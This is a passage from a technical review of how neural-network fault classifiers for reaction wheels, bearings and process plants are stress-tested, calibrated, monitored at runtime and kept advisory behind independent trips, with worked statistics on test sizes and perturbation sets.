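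The developer then collects stress scenarios. Windmann and colleagues prefer real ones, such as the data from one difficult machine, but accept simulated sensor faults where near-failures are scarce. The developer increases the severity of each simulated fault in steps and plots the results, because an average could hide a sharp drop in accuracy. In an invented example, a classifier's accuracy is 96% without drift, 95% with 1% drift, 93% with 2% and 71% with 4%. An operator who recalibrates the sensors before they drift by 2% can accept this classifier, but should not postpone the recalibration, because accuracy falls sharply between 2% and 4% drift.

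Windmann and colleagues demonstrated the card by filling one in for a model that forecasts the penicillin concentration in a fermentation tank. Most of the work was organizing the data and scenarios, after which software could generate the rest almost automatically. Because the fermentation was simulated, the example shows that the card is practical but not that it predicts failures in a real plant. The card also covers only the model, not the hardware and software around it.

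### Calibration and drift

An operator who weighs missed faults against false alarms needs well-calibrated probabilities. To check them, the developer groups test windows by the network's confidence in its grade and compares that confidence with the share of correct grades in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap over all groups:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |share correct in group b − average confidence in group b|

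Here n_b is the number of windows in group b, and n is the total. Suppose the network grades 800 windows with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, then grades another 200 with 70% confidence and gets 60% right. The error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

Windmann and colleagues suggest temperature scaling as one correction. Software normally turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant T, which the developer chooses on separate data. Take the scores 0.3, 9.0, 2.0 and −1.4 for "no C", C1, C2 and C3. Without scaling, C1 has a probability of 99.9%, and C2 and C3 together have 0.1%. With T = 2, C1 falls to 95% and the two more urgent grades rise to 3.4%. C1 is still the most probable grade. But if under-grading is 50 times as bad as over-grading,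 the threshold for a more urgent grade is about 2%, so the correction changes what the operator should do.

The overall calibration error can hide poor calibration on rare faults. If one window in 1,000 has a D3 fault, even very inaccurate probabilities for those windows barely affect the average. A network may also be well calibrated on clean data but overconfident when a sensor fails, so Windmann and colleagues want developers to report calibration for every stress scenario.

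Once the model is in service, the operator checks whether the incoming data still resemble the training data. One measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the training windows had an average dry friction below 1.2, but only 60% of last month's windows did, the gap is at least 0.3. A wheel produces 180 four-hour windows in a month. Even if nothing has changed, the gap for 180 independent windows will exceed 0.1 about one time in twenty, so the operator can't treat smaller gaps as evidence of drift.

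Drift is ambiguous when the model is meant to find faults. Rising friction could mean that a sensor is drifting, that the satellite is turning more often or that the wheel is failing. An operator who retrains the network on recent data to stop the drift warnings might teach it to treat a failing wheel as normal. Drift monitoring also doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody can inspect the bearing in orbit to check the grades.

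### Forecasters with faulty inputs

In 2026, two research groups published large benchmarks of how models perform on faulty inputs. Both tested forecasters, which predict future values of a time series, rather than classifiers.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on six sets of data on electricity and weather. They simulated four kinds of fault at five levels of difficulty:

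- a brief shock whose timing is also distorted
- a break in the usual relationship between several channels
- a change in the signal's trend and rhythm, with readings missing around the change
- a sensor fault that spreads to other channels

For each of the 120 combinations of data, fault and level, the researchers compared forecasts from 20 clean windows with forecasts from faulty copies of the same windows. They placed each fault where it was likely to affect the forecast most.

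The most accurate models on clean data tended to be among the least robust. The rank correlation between accuracy and robustness was −0.544, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. These are some of the results:

| Model | Error, clean data | Error, faulty data | Rank for accuracy | Rank for robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 1 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 2 | 18 |
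| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 3 | 21 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 12 | 3 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 14 | 2 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.4 | 16 | 1 |
| Repeat the last reading | 1.238 | 129.5 | 21 | 4 |

The errors are mean squared errors. The robustness ranks use the median percentage increase in error, so a few extreme cases hardly affect them. TimesFM is a foundation model trained in advance on large collections of time series. Zhao and colleagues did not retrain it for these data.

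The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model. With brief shocks and broken relationships, the median error rose by no more than 18% for any model, and the accuracy ranking barely changed. With changes of trend and spreading sensor faults, the accuracy ranking was almost useless for predicting the errors on faulty data. All 884 cases in which a model's error grew at least tenfold involved one of these last two kinds of fault.

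Two features of the design make the result less alarming than it looks. First, the correct forecast is always the undisturbed future, even when the faulty input shows a new trend, so models that largely ignore recent readings outperform those that follow them closely. In a fault classifier, ignoring a sudden change could be disastrous, because the change may be the fault. Second, many of the simulated faults are very large. If the readings are in standard deviations, as is usual for these data, an error of 129.5 for a forecast that repeats the last reading means that this reading was typically more than ten standard deviations off. A simple range check would catch many such inputs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the faults instead of taking them from incident logs.

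*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses milder faults that are more familiar from practice. Its eight scenarios are drift, weakened signals, noise, spikes, two kinds of timing error, stuck sensors and missing data. For example, drift reaches at most 0.75 standard deviations, and a gap in the data lasts at most half of the 96-hour window. The study applied each scenario, at a random severity between zero and the maximum, to data from an air-quality station, a wind turbine, an electrical transformer and freeway sensors.

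The experiments showed no simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness. On the air-quality data, a GRU (a recurrent network similar to an LSTM) had the lowest error both on clean data and in its worst fault scenario. On the wind-turbine data, two models narrowly beat the GRU on clean data but did worse under faults. On the freeway data, the most accurate model on clean data had the second-largest relative increase in error. None of the seven methods for improving robustness helped in every case. Adversarial training, for example, reduced the effect of faults on the air-quality and wind-turbine data but increased it on the freeway data.

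The two benchmarks also report very different increases in error. The error from simply repeating the last reading grew by a factor of 106 on average in TS-Fault, but by a factor of only 1.32 in the worst scenario on the wind-turbine data of Windmann and colleagues. A robustness score therefore means little without the list of faults and their sizes. Windmann and colleagues write that their scores cannot certify safety, and that a developer must still test the model against faults recorded from the actual system.

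Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, turned forecasts into alarms, which made the task more like fault classification. The models forecast the electric current in the plasma of a fusion experiment, and an alarm sounds if the predicted current falls too far. In 300 recorded experiments, two of the instruments always lost their data together because they shared a trigger. A stress test that removed data at random would not reproduce that pattern.

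Gupta trained the models on clean data and then removed readings. When readings were missing at random, repeating the last valid one restored nearly all of an LSTM's lost performance. This hardly helped when the missing readings were those just before the forecast, which is when a plasma disruption is most likely to disable sensors. The LSTM's alarm missed every disruption when those readings were replaced with zeros, but caught every one when they were replaced with average values. Filling in missing readings is part of preprocessing, so testing the network alone would not have revealed this difference. However, all 50 test experiments ended in a disruption, so an alarm that was always on would also have caught them all.

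*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) is a similar benchmark for virtual sensors, which calculate quantities that no instrument measures directly, such as the friction in a reaction wheel.

### Stress tests of fault classifiers

Comparable tests of fault classifiers mostly use random noise. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026) describes a compact ResNet for power systems in aircraft and spacecraft. Its accuracy stayed above 96% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and above 92% at 5 dB, where the signal has about three times the power of the noise. The researchers had also added noise to the training data, so the training partly covered the test conditions.

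*A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026) reports 99.75% on clean signals and 92.50% on noisy ones. The researchers trained a new network for every noise level, so their result shows how well a network can do when the developer knows the noise in advance. Operators need to know how well it does when noise increases unexpectedly.

These figures seem to contradict the reaction-wheel study, in which the networks always lost their robustness at signal-to-noise ratios below 35 dB. This is partly because the studies measure different things. An accuracy of 92% means that the network graded 92% of noisy signals correctly, whereas a network is not robust if even one histogram in the envelope gets a different grade. The machines and preprocessing also differ. Accuracy is more useful to an operator who expects ordinary random noise, provided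 that the test noise resembles the noise in service.

Longuet and colleagues did most of the work for a realistic stress test when they ran disturbed signals through the real preprocessing. To complete the test, they would only need to record the grade of each disturbed copy. The results would show how often drift or missing data leads to under-grading in the deployed pipeline, including for faults A and B, which the verification left out.

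### What an error-free test establishes

Suppose a classifier gets a share p of windows wrong, and a tester picks n windows independently. The probability of seeing no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a network's error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n such trials without an error, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

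| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 for the last row.

The reaction-wheel data include 875 series with fault D. The developers used 40% of the labelled data for training, which leaves about 525 of these series for validation. The classifier recognized the fault class in all of them, which supports an error rate below 0.57%, or about one missed fault in 175. This bound applies only to recognizing fault D, since the classifier often got the urgency level wrong.

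A simulator could generate 30,000 series with fault D, but no operator will ever have 30,000 real wheels with that fault. Tests on real equipment can therefore establish a low rate of false positives much more easily than a low rate of missed faults.

### The limits of testing, and two replies

When lives depend on software that must almost never fail, it is impractical to show by testing alone that it is reliable enough. In civil aviation, a common target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to show this, which would take a thousand copies running day and night about 340 years.

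Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They also rejected two alternatives. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but Butler and Finelli found that these also need too much testing. The other is to run several separately written programs and compare their answers, which works best if the programs fail independently.

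Butler and Finelli's doubts about independence apply to neural networks too. If three networks each misgrade 1% of windows independently, at least two will be wrong in only 0.03% of windows. But networks trained on the same data tend to misgrade the same windows. All three could grade a D2 fault as D3 because the histograms overlap, and a majority vote would not correct the error.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. Suppose an engineer has no prior opinion about the failure rate, so that every rate seems equally likely, and the system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

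t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of running another million. An engineer who is confident that it will run the million hours must have had other reasons for confidence before the test began.

One reply is that engineers often have other reasons for confidence, such as a simple design, a proof about part of the system or experience with similar products. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a classifier misses one fault in 10,000, and otherwise expects it to miss one in 1,000. If the classifier then detects 3,000 faults without a miss, the engineer can be over 99% sure of the lower rate, after a tenth of the trials in the table. But if the alternative is two misses in 10,000, the same test raises the engineer's confidence only from 90% to 92%. Prior evidence helps most when it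 rules out error rates just above the target, which are the hardest to rule out.

The other reply relies on service records. A hundred satellites, each with four wheels, produce 2,400 four-hour windows a day, or 30,000 in less than two weeks. But nearly all of those windows are normal, so they provide little evidence about missed faults. A missed fault may not appear in the record if the wheel keeps running. And once the developer retrains the network, the existing record applies to an older version.

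Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He also argues that when measurement is possible, engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Most fault classifiers don't need to be as reliable as flight controls, because a missed warning does not usually destroy the machine at once. Missing fewer than one fault in 1,000 may be good enough, and testing a classifier on 3,000 independent faults without a miss would support that. The main obstacle for these classifiers is finding that many real, independent faults.

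### Many windows from few bearings

In bearing studies, the test data are often not independent of the training data, because researchers record many windows from each bearing and put some in the training set and others in the test set. The network can then learn to recognize the individual bearing and recall its label, which is a form of data leakage.

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, illustrate this with 48 simulated bearings. Each has three features that indicate damage and one that only identifies the bearing. No method that relies on the damage features alone can exceed 90.3% accuracy, but logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, exceeded it when the test set contained bearings from the training set. On new bearings, a simple decision tree did better than logistic regression when the training set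 had at least four bearings. Testing on bearings used in training can therefore lead a developer to choose the worse model.

In several earlier studies of real bearings, accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 40 and 60% when the researchers tested on bearings that were not in the training set. But holding out those bearings left fewer for training, which could explain part of the drop. Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set, and they still found that leakage inflated the results. They also found that the number of different bearings in the training data strongly affects how well a model handles new ones.

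The problem remains common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025, 16 of which reported accuracies above 98%. Of the 18, eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, usually the load, and one did not explain its split. Splitting by load still puts data from the same bearing in both the training and test sets, although it looks rigorous.

This changes how to interpret the near-perfect results that Chen and colleagues obtained on the Case Western data. According to Vieira and colleagues, each combination of damaged part and damage size in that data set comes from a different bearing. Chen and colleagues used those combinations as classes, so their training and test sets almost certainly shared bearings. Because there is only one bearing per severity grade, no test on these data can show whether the network measures the size of the damage or recognizes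 the bearing.

Leakage and repeated measurements also undermine the 3/n rule. If each machine contributes m windows, and the errors in two windows from the same machine have correlation ρ, the windows are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 100 windows from each of 100 machines and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 windows are worth about 198 trials. An error-free test then supports a bound of about 1.5%, not 0.03%. If all windows from a bearing succeed or fail together, ten bearings without an error rule out only error rates above about 26%.

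The splitting rules on the Robustness Card would prevent most of this leakage if the developer splits by machine. Splitting by time would not be enough, because the same bearing could still appear in both periods.

### Faults that the data do not contain

Even a clean split does not make simulated data resemble data from equipment in service. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues warn that real data from reaction wheels may contain imperfections that cause additional false changepoints. They aimed for at most about one false changepoint per million readings, or 0.08 per window. If imperfections made false changepoints ten times as common, there would be an average of about 0.8 per window. The software can discard some false changepoints, but more than a few make the calculation much slower and less predictable.

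A simulator also produces only the faults its designers put in. The reaction-wheel classifier has to give an unfamiliar fault one of its known grades or call it normal. A developer could get some idea of which it would do by leaving one known fault class out of the training data and checking how the classifier grades series from that class. If it grades most of them as normal, the operator should not take a normal grade as evidence against faults in general. But an unknown fault might behave differently from the one the developer left out.

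The viscous friction in a healthy wheel depends on the lubricant's age as well as its temperature and pressure, so normal ageing might slowly push a healthy wheel over the threshold for fault B. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues divide the readings by averages from historical data. If operators updated those averages to compensate for ageing, they would change the size of every friction jump by the same percentage. In the verification study, this amplitude scaling strongly affected the grades once it exceeded 2%. An update could therefore cause wrong urgency levels, so operators would have to repeat the tests after each update.

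Proofs based on recorded or simulated series have the same weakness. Longuet and colleagues verified the networks around simulated series, so a series from a real wheel with a different pattern of friction could fall outside every perturbation set. They also drew their regions for C1, C3 and "no C" around simulated histograms, and real histograms may often lie outside those regions.

The 3/n rule applies to these proofs too. For each disturbance, Longuet and colleagues checked 300 series for "no C". Even if all 300 had been robust, up to 1% of new series from the same simulator might not be, and that bound would not apply to wheels in orbit.

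## The case for limiting what the classifier may decide

Both a proof and a stress test can miss a fault that never appeared in the training data. Some engineers therefore want safety not to depend on the network at all. They think a simple device with a fixed limit should stop the machine before it does harm, and the maintenance staff should use the classifier's grades only as advice. A wrong grade could then waste time or money, but it could not prevent the shutdown.

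### Protection that works without the network

Process plants already follow this principle. Their engineers treat an automatic shutdown, called a trip, as one of several independent protection layers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can keep a scenario from reaching its harmful end, whatever started it. The core attributes it lists include reliability, auditability and management of change. Management of change is hard to apply to a network that its developer keeps retraining.

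Failure probabilities multiply only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a pump's temperature trip fails on 1 in 100 occasions when it should act, and the staff who receive the classifier's warning fail to act on 1 in 10. If these failures are independent, both layers fail on about 1 in 1,000 occasions. But suppose half of the trip's failures come from its sensor, and the classifier uses the same sensor. Both layers then fail whenever the sensor does, so they fail together on about 1 in 180 occasions.

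The 1 in 10 figure for the staff is a conventional assumption. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that an operator who has to act is part of the safety system, and gives this figure as typical for a well-designed system. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* notes that many practitioners struggle to decide how much credit to give an alarm, because the response is manual.

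Dowell (2018) insists in *Understanding IPL Boundaries* that a layer's failure probability include everything inside its boundary. For a classifier's warning, that means the sensor, the deployed pipeline, the display and the person. If the sensor fails on 2% of occasions, the classifier misses 5% of faults and the person fails on 10%, the whole layer fails on about 16%. Cutting the classifier's misses to 0.4%, the reaction-wheel classifier's miss rate for detecting any fault, lowers the layer's failure rate to about 12%, and a perfect network would hardly improve on that. As long as a person has to act on the grade, a proof about the network adds little to the safety engineers can claim for the layer.

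*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, recommends similar limits. The agencies write that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants. They accept small predictive models more readily, and list fault detection and maintenance forecasts among the established or potential uses. In their example, a maintenance system can read plant data but not change anything. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no persistent connection back in. A classifier that cannot send commands cannot disable a trip, however badly it misgrades a fault.

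The process industry's main safety standard does not address the use of neural networks for trips, as Fink and colleagues note in their review of controllers at CERN. But a trip helps only if its limit is right, and the fixed limit at East Palestine did not stop the train in time. If a classifier could have recognized the trend earlier, forbidding it to stop trains would also have had a drawback.

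### Fallback and abstention

CISA advises operators to set thresholds for reverting to a system without AI when the AI performs poorly. The reaction-wheel classifier could fall back on its physical friction model, with the software comparing average friction with fixed limits. This check would reveal faults A and B but probably miss many cases of C and D. It uses the same speed and current readings as the networks, so it would not help if a sensor failed.

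The simplest reason to distrust a grade is a low probability. The scores 0.3, 2.1, 2.0 and −1.4 for "no C", C1, C2 and C3 give a probability of 48% for C1 and 43% for C2. If the software abstains whenever the top probability is below 80%, it passes this window to a person.

To see how much work this creates, take 300 series with fault D, 100 at each level. At the published error rates, the classifier grades about 261 correctly and 39 incorrectly. Suppose, using invented rates, that the 80% rule stops four in five of the wrong grades and 15% of the right ones. People then have to grade 70 of the 300 faults, more than half of which the classifier had graded correctly. The classifier gets about 3% of the remaining 230 wrong, compared with 13% of all 300 without the rule.

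Normal windows would add far more work. Suppose 100 of 100,000 windows contain fault D, and the rule also stops 2% of the normal windows. Staff then receive about 2,000 normal windows and 23 faulty ones. A hundred satellites produce 100,000 windows in six weeks, so staff would have to review nearly 50 a day and would find a fault about every other day.

A fixed limit on the top probability also doesn't account for the different costs of errors. Suppose a missed urgent fault costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, and a review costs half as much as a false alarm and always gives the right answer. A review then has the lowest expected cost when the probability of an urgent fault is between 1% and 50%. A window with a 97% probability of being normal and a 3% probability of an urgent fault falls in this range, but the 80% rule would pass it as normal.

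### Monitoring the network's internal values

A network can also give a very high score to an input unlike anything in its training data. A runtime monitor checks for such inputs while the classifier is in service. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) describes a monitor that uses the lowest and highest value of each monitored unit for the training inputs of a class. If the network later assigns an input to that class but a unit's value is outside this range, the monitor rejects the answer.

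The network from the worked proof, with h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) and a margin of h2 − 2h1, shows how this works. Suppose the training data contain four windows with the grade in question:

| Window | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Margin | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| Training 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| Training 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | – |
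| Training 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | – |
| New 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.42 | Accept |
| New 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Reject |
| New 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Accept |

The monitor records a range of 0 to 0.10 for h1 and 0.35 to 0.65 for h2. The second new window has a larger margin than any training window, so a rule based on low scores would let it through, but the monitor rejects it because h2 is too high. The monitor misses the third window, whose two sensors disagree by 0.6, far more than in training, because the network gives it the same hidden values as the first training window. No monitor of these two units can detect the disagreement, but a range check on the raw readings would.

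A single wide range can also include values that no correctly classified input produced. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one unit's values for correctly classified inputs lie either between 0.078 and 0.222 or between 0.69 and 0.79. A monitor using a single range would accept a new value of 0.58, whereas one using two separate ranges would reject it. Wu and colleagues also record ranges for inputs that the network misclassified. If a new input falls within both kinds of range, the monitor reports uncertainty, which would probably happen often with faults D2 and D3.

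Other monitors measure how far an input is from the known classes. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) describes one that reports an unknown fault if the nearest class is more than three standard deviations away, or if the distance to it is more than 0.3 times the distance to the second nearest. The second test could cause trouble with urgency levels. A window halfway between D2 and D3 has a ratio of 1, so the monitor would report it as unknown even though the fault is familiar.

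The regions that Longuet and colleagues proved for the fault C network could also serve as a monitor, but the software would then have to pass to people 11% of the C1 series, every C2 grade and every grade for fault D.

### How well monitors catch unfamiliar faults

Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery*, tested abstention on the Case Western bearing data. They left each of the six classes out of the training data in turn and checked how many windows from that class the software flagged as untrustworthy.

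Their methods obtain several predictions for each window, average the probabilities p̄ for each class c, and calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ_c p̄_c · log p̄_c

Entropy is zero if all predictions put the same class at 100%. It is 0.69 if half put one class at 100% and the other half put a different class at 100%. The deep ensemble here gets its predictions from four separately trained networks. The dropout method switches off random parts of one network, and a Bayesian network draws its weights at random. Both make ten predictions per window.

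| Method | Unfamiliar windows flagged, strict threshold | Familiar windows flagged, strict threshold | Unfamiliar windows flagged, looser threshold | Familiar windows flagged, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, two network designs | 97.5% | 10.3% | 89.1% | 1.8% |
| Ensemble, one network design | 93.9% | 14.6% | 80.2% | 3.3% |
| Dropout | 71.4% | 9.0% | 67.4% | 7.0% |
| Bayesian network | 70.4% | 14.9% | 61.0% | 8.3% |

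The researchers chose the looser threshold, which looks more practical, using examples of the class they had left out. An operator has no examples of a fault that nobody has seen, but can set the strict threshold using only familiar data. For the best ensemble, the strict threshold corresponds to a top probability of roughly 99.9% or more, so a developer who picks a round number such as 90% may let many unfamiliar faults through.

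The ensemble would probably flag more of the familiar windows in service than the table suggests, because the researchers randomly split overlapping windows from the same bearings between the training and test data.

The methods were much worse at detecting slight noise than strong noise. Jalayer and colleagues call a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB slight, but the reaction-wheel networks lost their robustness under far weaker noise. A monitor of this kind would therefore probably not detect the small disturbances that a robustness proof covers.

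Results for process plants vary more. Li, Atoui and Li (2025), in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, trained networks on 13 known conditions of the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant and then presented one unknown fault. They compared six standard rejection rules, including one that rejects an input when its top score is low. The rules rejected only 1 to 2% of known conditions, but the paper reports that on average they also accepted more than half of the unknown faults. The accuracies it lists imply that the top-score rule accepted roughly a third. That rule's overall accuracy was at least 92% when the unknown fault was the loss of a feed, but fell as low as 57% for another fault.

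Li and colleagues blame changes in how the plant runs. The same fault looks different at different production rates, so its examples form several clusters, and a single threshold fits them poorly. Their method gives each cluster its own centre and rejects windows that are unusually far from the nearest centre. It accepted only 1.28% of unknown faults as known and rejected 1.12% of known conditions.

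They also tested a real heating and cooling rig with two known conditions and one unknown fault. When the unknown fault was a blocked pipe, four of the standard rules had exactly the same accuracy, 29%, which suggests that they accepted every unknown window. A fifth rule, virtual-logit matching, was more than 99% accurate on the rig but only 74% accurate on the simulated plant, where the top-score rule was 83% accurate. A developer therefore can't choose a monitor based on its results on another machine.

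### How people use a graded warning

An advisory classifier is safe only if people treat its grades as advice. CISA warns that staff may rely on AI so much that they miss a danger when the AI does, and may lose the skills to run the plant without it. False alarms also distract them and can lead to further mistakes. These warnings are expert judgement, and HSE's 1 in 10 is a design assumption. Neither measures how often maintenance staff follow a wrong grade or overrule a right one.

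Letting the classifier abstain could worsen the loss of skill, because it would handle the ordinary cases and leave people mainly the difficult ones. Even without that loss, people are not a dependable fallback. Before the helicopter G-REDL crashed, engineers examined the metal particle and misidentified it.

The reviewers' workload depends heavily on the threshold. If a plant grades 500 machines once a day, Jalayer and colleagues' best ensemble would send people about 51 familiar windows at the strict threshold and 9 at the looser one. If each review takes 15 minutes, that is about 13 hours of work a day at the strict threshold and just over two at the looser one. Staff who review 50 healthy machines every day may begin to clear them without looking closely.

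CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses, and asking for outputs that explain how the system reached its result. It also wants operators to know how the number of false positives compares with the number of real faults. For graded faults, the display could help by showing the second most likely grade. A planner who sees "C1 48%, C2 43%" instead of just "C1" has a reason to look again.

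### When advice becomes a decision

Critics of this approach point out that an advisory grade still determines which machine the staff inspect first. Suppose a crew can open two pumps a week and the classifier has flagged ten, four at level 3 and six at level 2. If one of the six is really at level 3, the crew will reach it in the third, fourth or fifth week, about two weeks later on average than if the grade had been right. In its example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, CISA names premature replacement as the risk of a wrong prediction and does not mention a missed failure.

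The trip still protects the pump during those weeks if it measures the right quantity and acts in time. A plant can also keep its regular inspections and use the classifier only to bring them forward. A false negative then leaves the machine no worse off than without the classifier, unless the crew's time is taken up by machines it graded too severely. However, the plant gives up the savings from skipping unnecessary inspections, which may be why it bought the classifier.

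An operator may not be able to respond to a satellite fault in time. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues designed their algorithm to run on board in about a tenth of a second, partly because the growing number of satellites requires more automation. The on-board software could be limited to steps that the ground station can reverse. For example, it could rest a suspect wheel and turn the satellite with the other three until an operator responds. It should not release lubricant, because that cannot be undone. Resting a wheel is safe only while the other three work, so the software would need a fixed rule that checks this first.

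CERN expects people to become the limiting factor in aligning the bent crystals in the Large Hadron Collider. These crystals steer stray particles into an absorber, but only when they point in almost exactly the right direction. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) study a neural network that helps with the alignment. As a crystal rotates, the network grades windows of two radiation signals as "channeling", "partial well" or "no channeling". An expert uses the resulting probabilities to find the right region, and numerical methods then refine the angle.

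Under this arrangement, the network's errors do little harm. The experts usually align the crystals with low-intensity beams. If the network falsely reports channeling, the scan may stop too early and leave the crystal poorly aligned. If the network misses the right angle, the experts have to scan again. But beam time is scarce, and Fink and colleagues write that in future machines human operators "cannot be the sole bottleneck". CERN could automate the clear cases and keep experts for the rest, but the safety of the clear cases would then depend on the network and its monitor.

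That monitor also needs evidence that it works. Even if it caught all six classes that Jalayer and colleagues left out, and those six were a random sample of possible faults, this would rule out only miss rates above about 39%.

Correctly flagging an input as unfamiliar can also be unhelpful. Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, point out that such an input does not necessarily mean that the system will violate a safety requirement. Their monitor instead predicts the system's behavior and warns if it is about to violate a stated requirement. They tested it on predicting collisions of small-scale and racing cars. A similar monitor for a reaction wheel might forecast whether friction will exceed the torque the motor can deliver. It could warn of a dangerous fault without recognizing its class, but it would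 have to forecast friction accurately for faults that nobody has recorded.

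## Which disturbances a guarantee should cover

Supporters of proof and supporters of realistic testing disagree most directly about the perturbation set, since a guarantee covers nothing outside it.

### A fixed limit on every reading

Most proofs use a norm-bounded set. A norm measures the size of the difference between two signals. The L∞ norm is the largest difference in any single reading, so the set for a signal s is

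P_ε(s) = all x with |x_k − s_k| ≤ ε for every reading k

The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A limit on it allows a large change in one reading or tiny changes in many. Longuet and colleagues associate the L∞ set with images and chose other disturbances for their time series.

The advantage of a norm-bounded set is that nobody has to predict which kinds of disturbance will occur. A proof for ε = 0.05 covers noise, drift, scale error and any mixture of them, as long as no reading changes by more than 0.05.

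A harmless disturbance can change the readings as much as a fault does. For example, if a vibration signal swings between −1 and 1 with 20 readings per cycle, a clock that is late by one reading changes some readings by 0.31, although the machine's condition is the same. A set with ε = 0.31 around a healthy signal includes the delayed signal, but it also includes the signal from a damaged bearing that adds impacts of height 0.3. A classifier that is robust on this set has to give the healthy and damaged signals the same grade, so no correct classifier can pass.

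The set also includes errors that switch between +0.31 and −0.31 in whatever pattern most changes the network's output. In a window of 630 readings, independent errors would match a given pattern of signs less than once in 10¹⁸⁹ windows. A small ε avoids most of these problems, but the set then leaves out delays and lost readings. Critics of norm-bounded proofs are right that the set can include unrealistic errors and omit realistic ones, though it omits drift and scale errors only if they exceed ε.

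### Disturbances with one or two parameters

The alternative is to model how a sensor goes wrong. Several common disturbances need only one parameter, θ:

| Disturbance | Altered reading |
|---|---|
| Constant offset | s_k + θ |
| Steady drift | s_k + θ·k |
| Scale error | (1 + θ)·s_k |
| Delay of up to one reading | (1 − θ)·s_k + θ·s_(k−1) |

The last formula interpolates between neighbouring readings. All four formulas have the form x = s + θv, where v is a fixed direction, so the altered signals lie on a straight line instead of filling a box with 630 dimensions. Combining an offset with a scale error takes two parameters, and the altered signals then lie on a flat surface.

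An unmodified verifier can handle such a set if the developer puts an extra layer in front of the network. The layer takes θ as its only input and has weights v and constants s, so its output is s + θv. The verifier then checks a normal network with one input over that input's permitted range.

Lost data do not fit this form, but checking their effect may not require a verifier. Suppose one gap of up to 63 readings occurs somewhere in a 630-reading window, and the software fills it with the last valid reading. There are only about 38,000 such gaps, so a computer can test the network on each one. Scattered losses are harder to check because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of lost readings.

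Refaeli and colleagues used an extra layer for their wildfire detector, a network that receives two small infrared images, an earlier one without fire and the current one. They took 2,011 pairs of real backgrounds and added a simulated fire to the current image in each. The extra layer's weights are the fire's pattern, its constants are the background, and its input is the fire's intensity. They asked whether making the fire up to twice as strong could lower the network's score below its original value.

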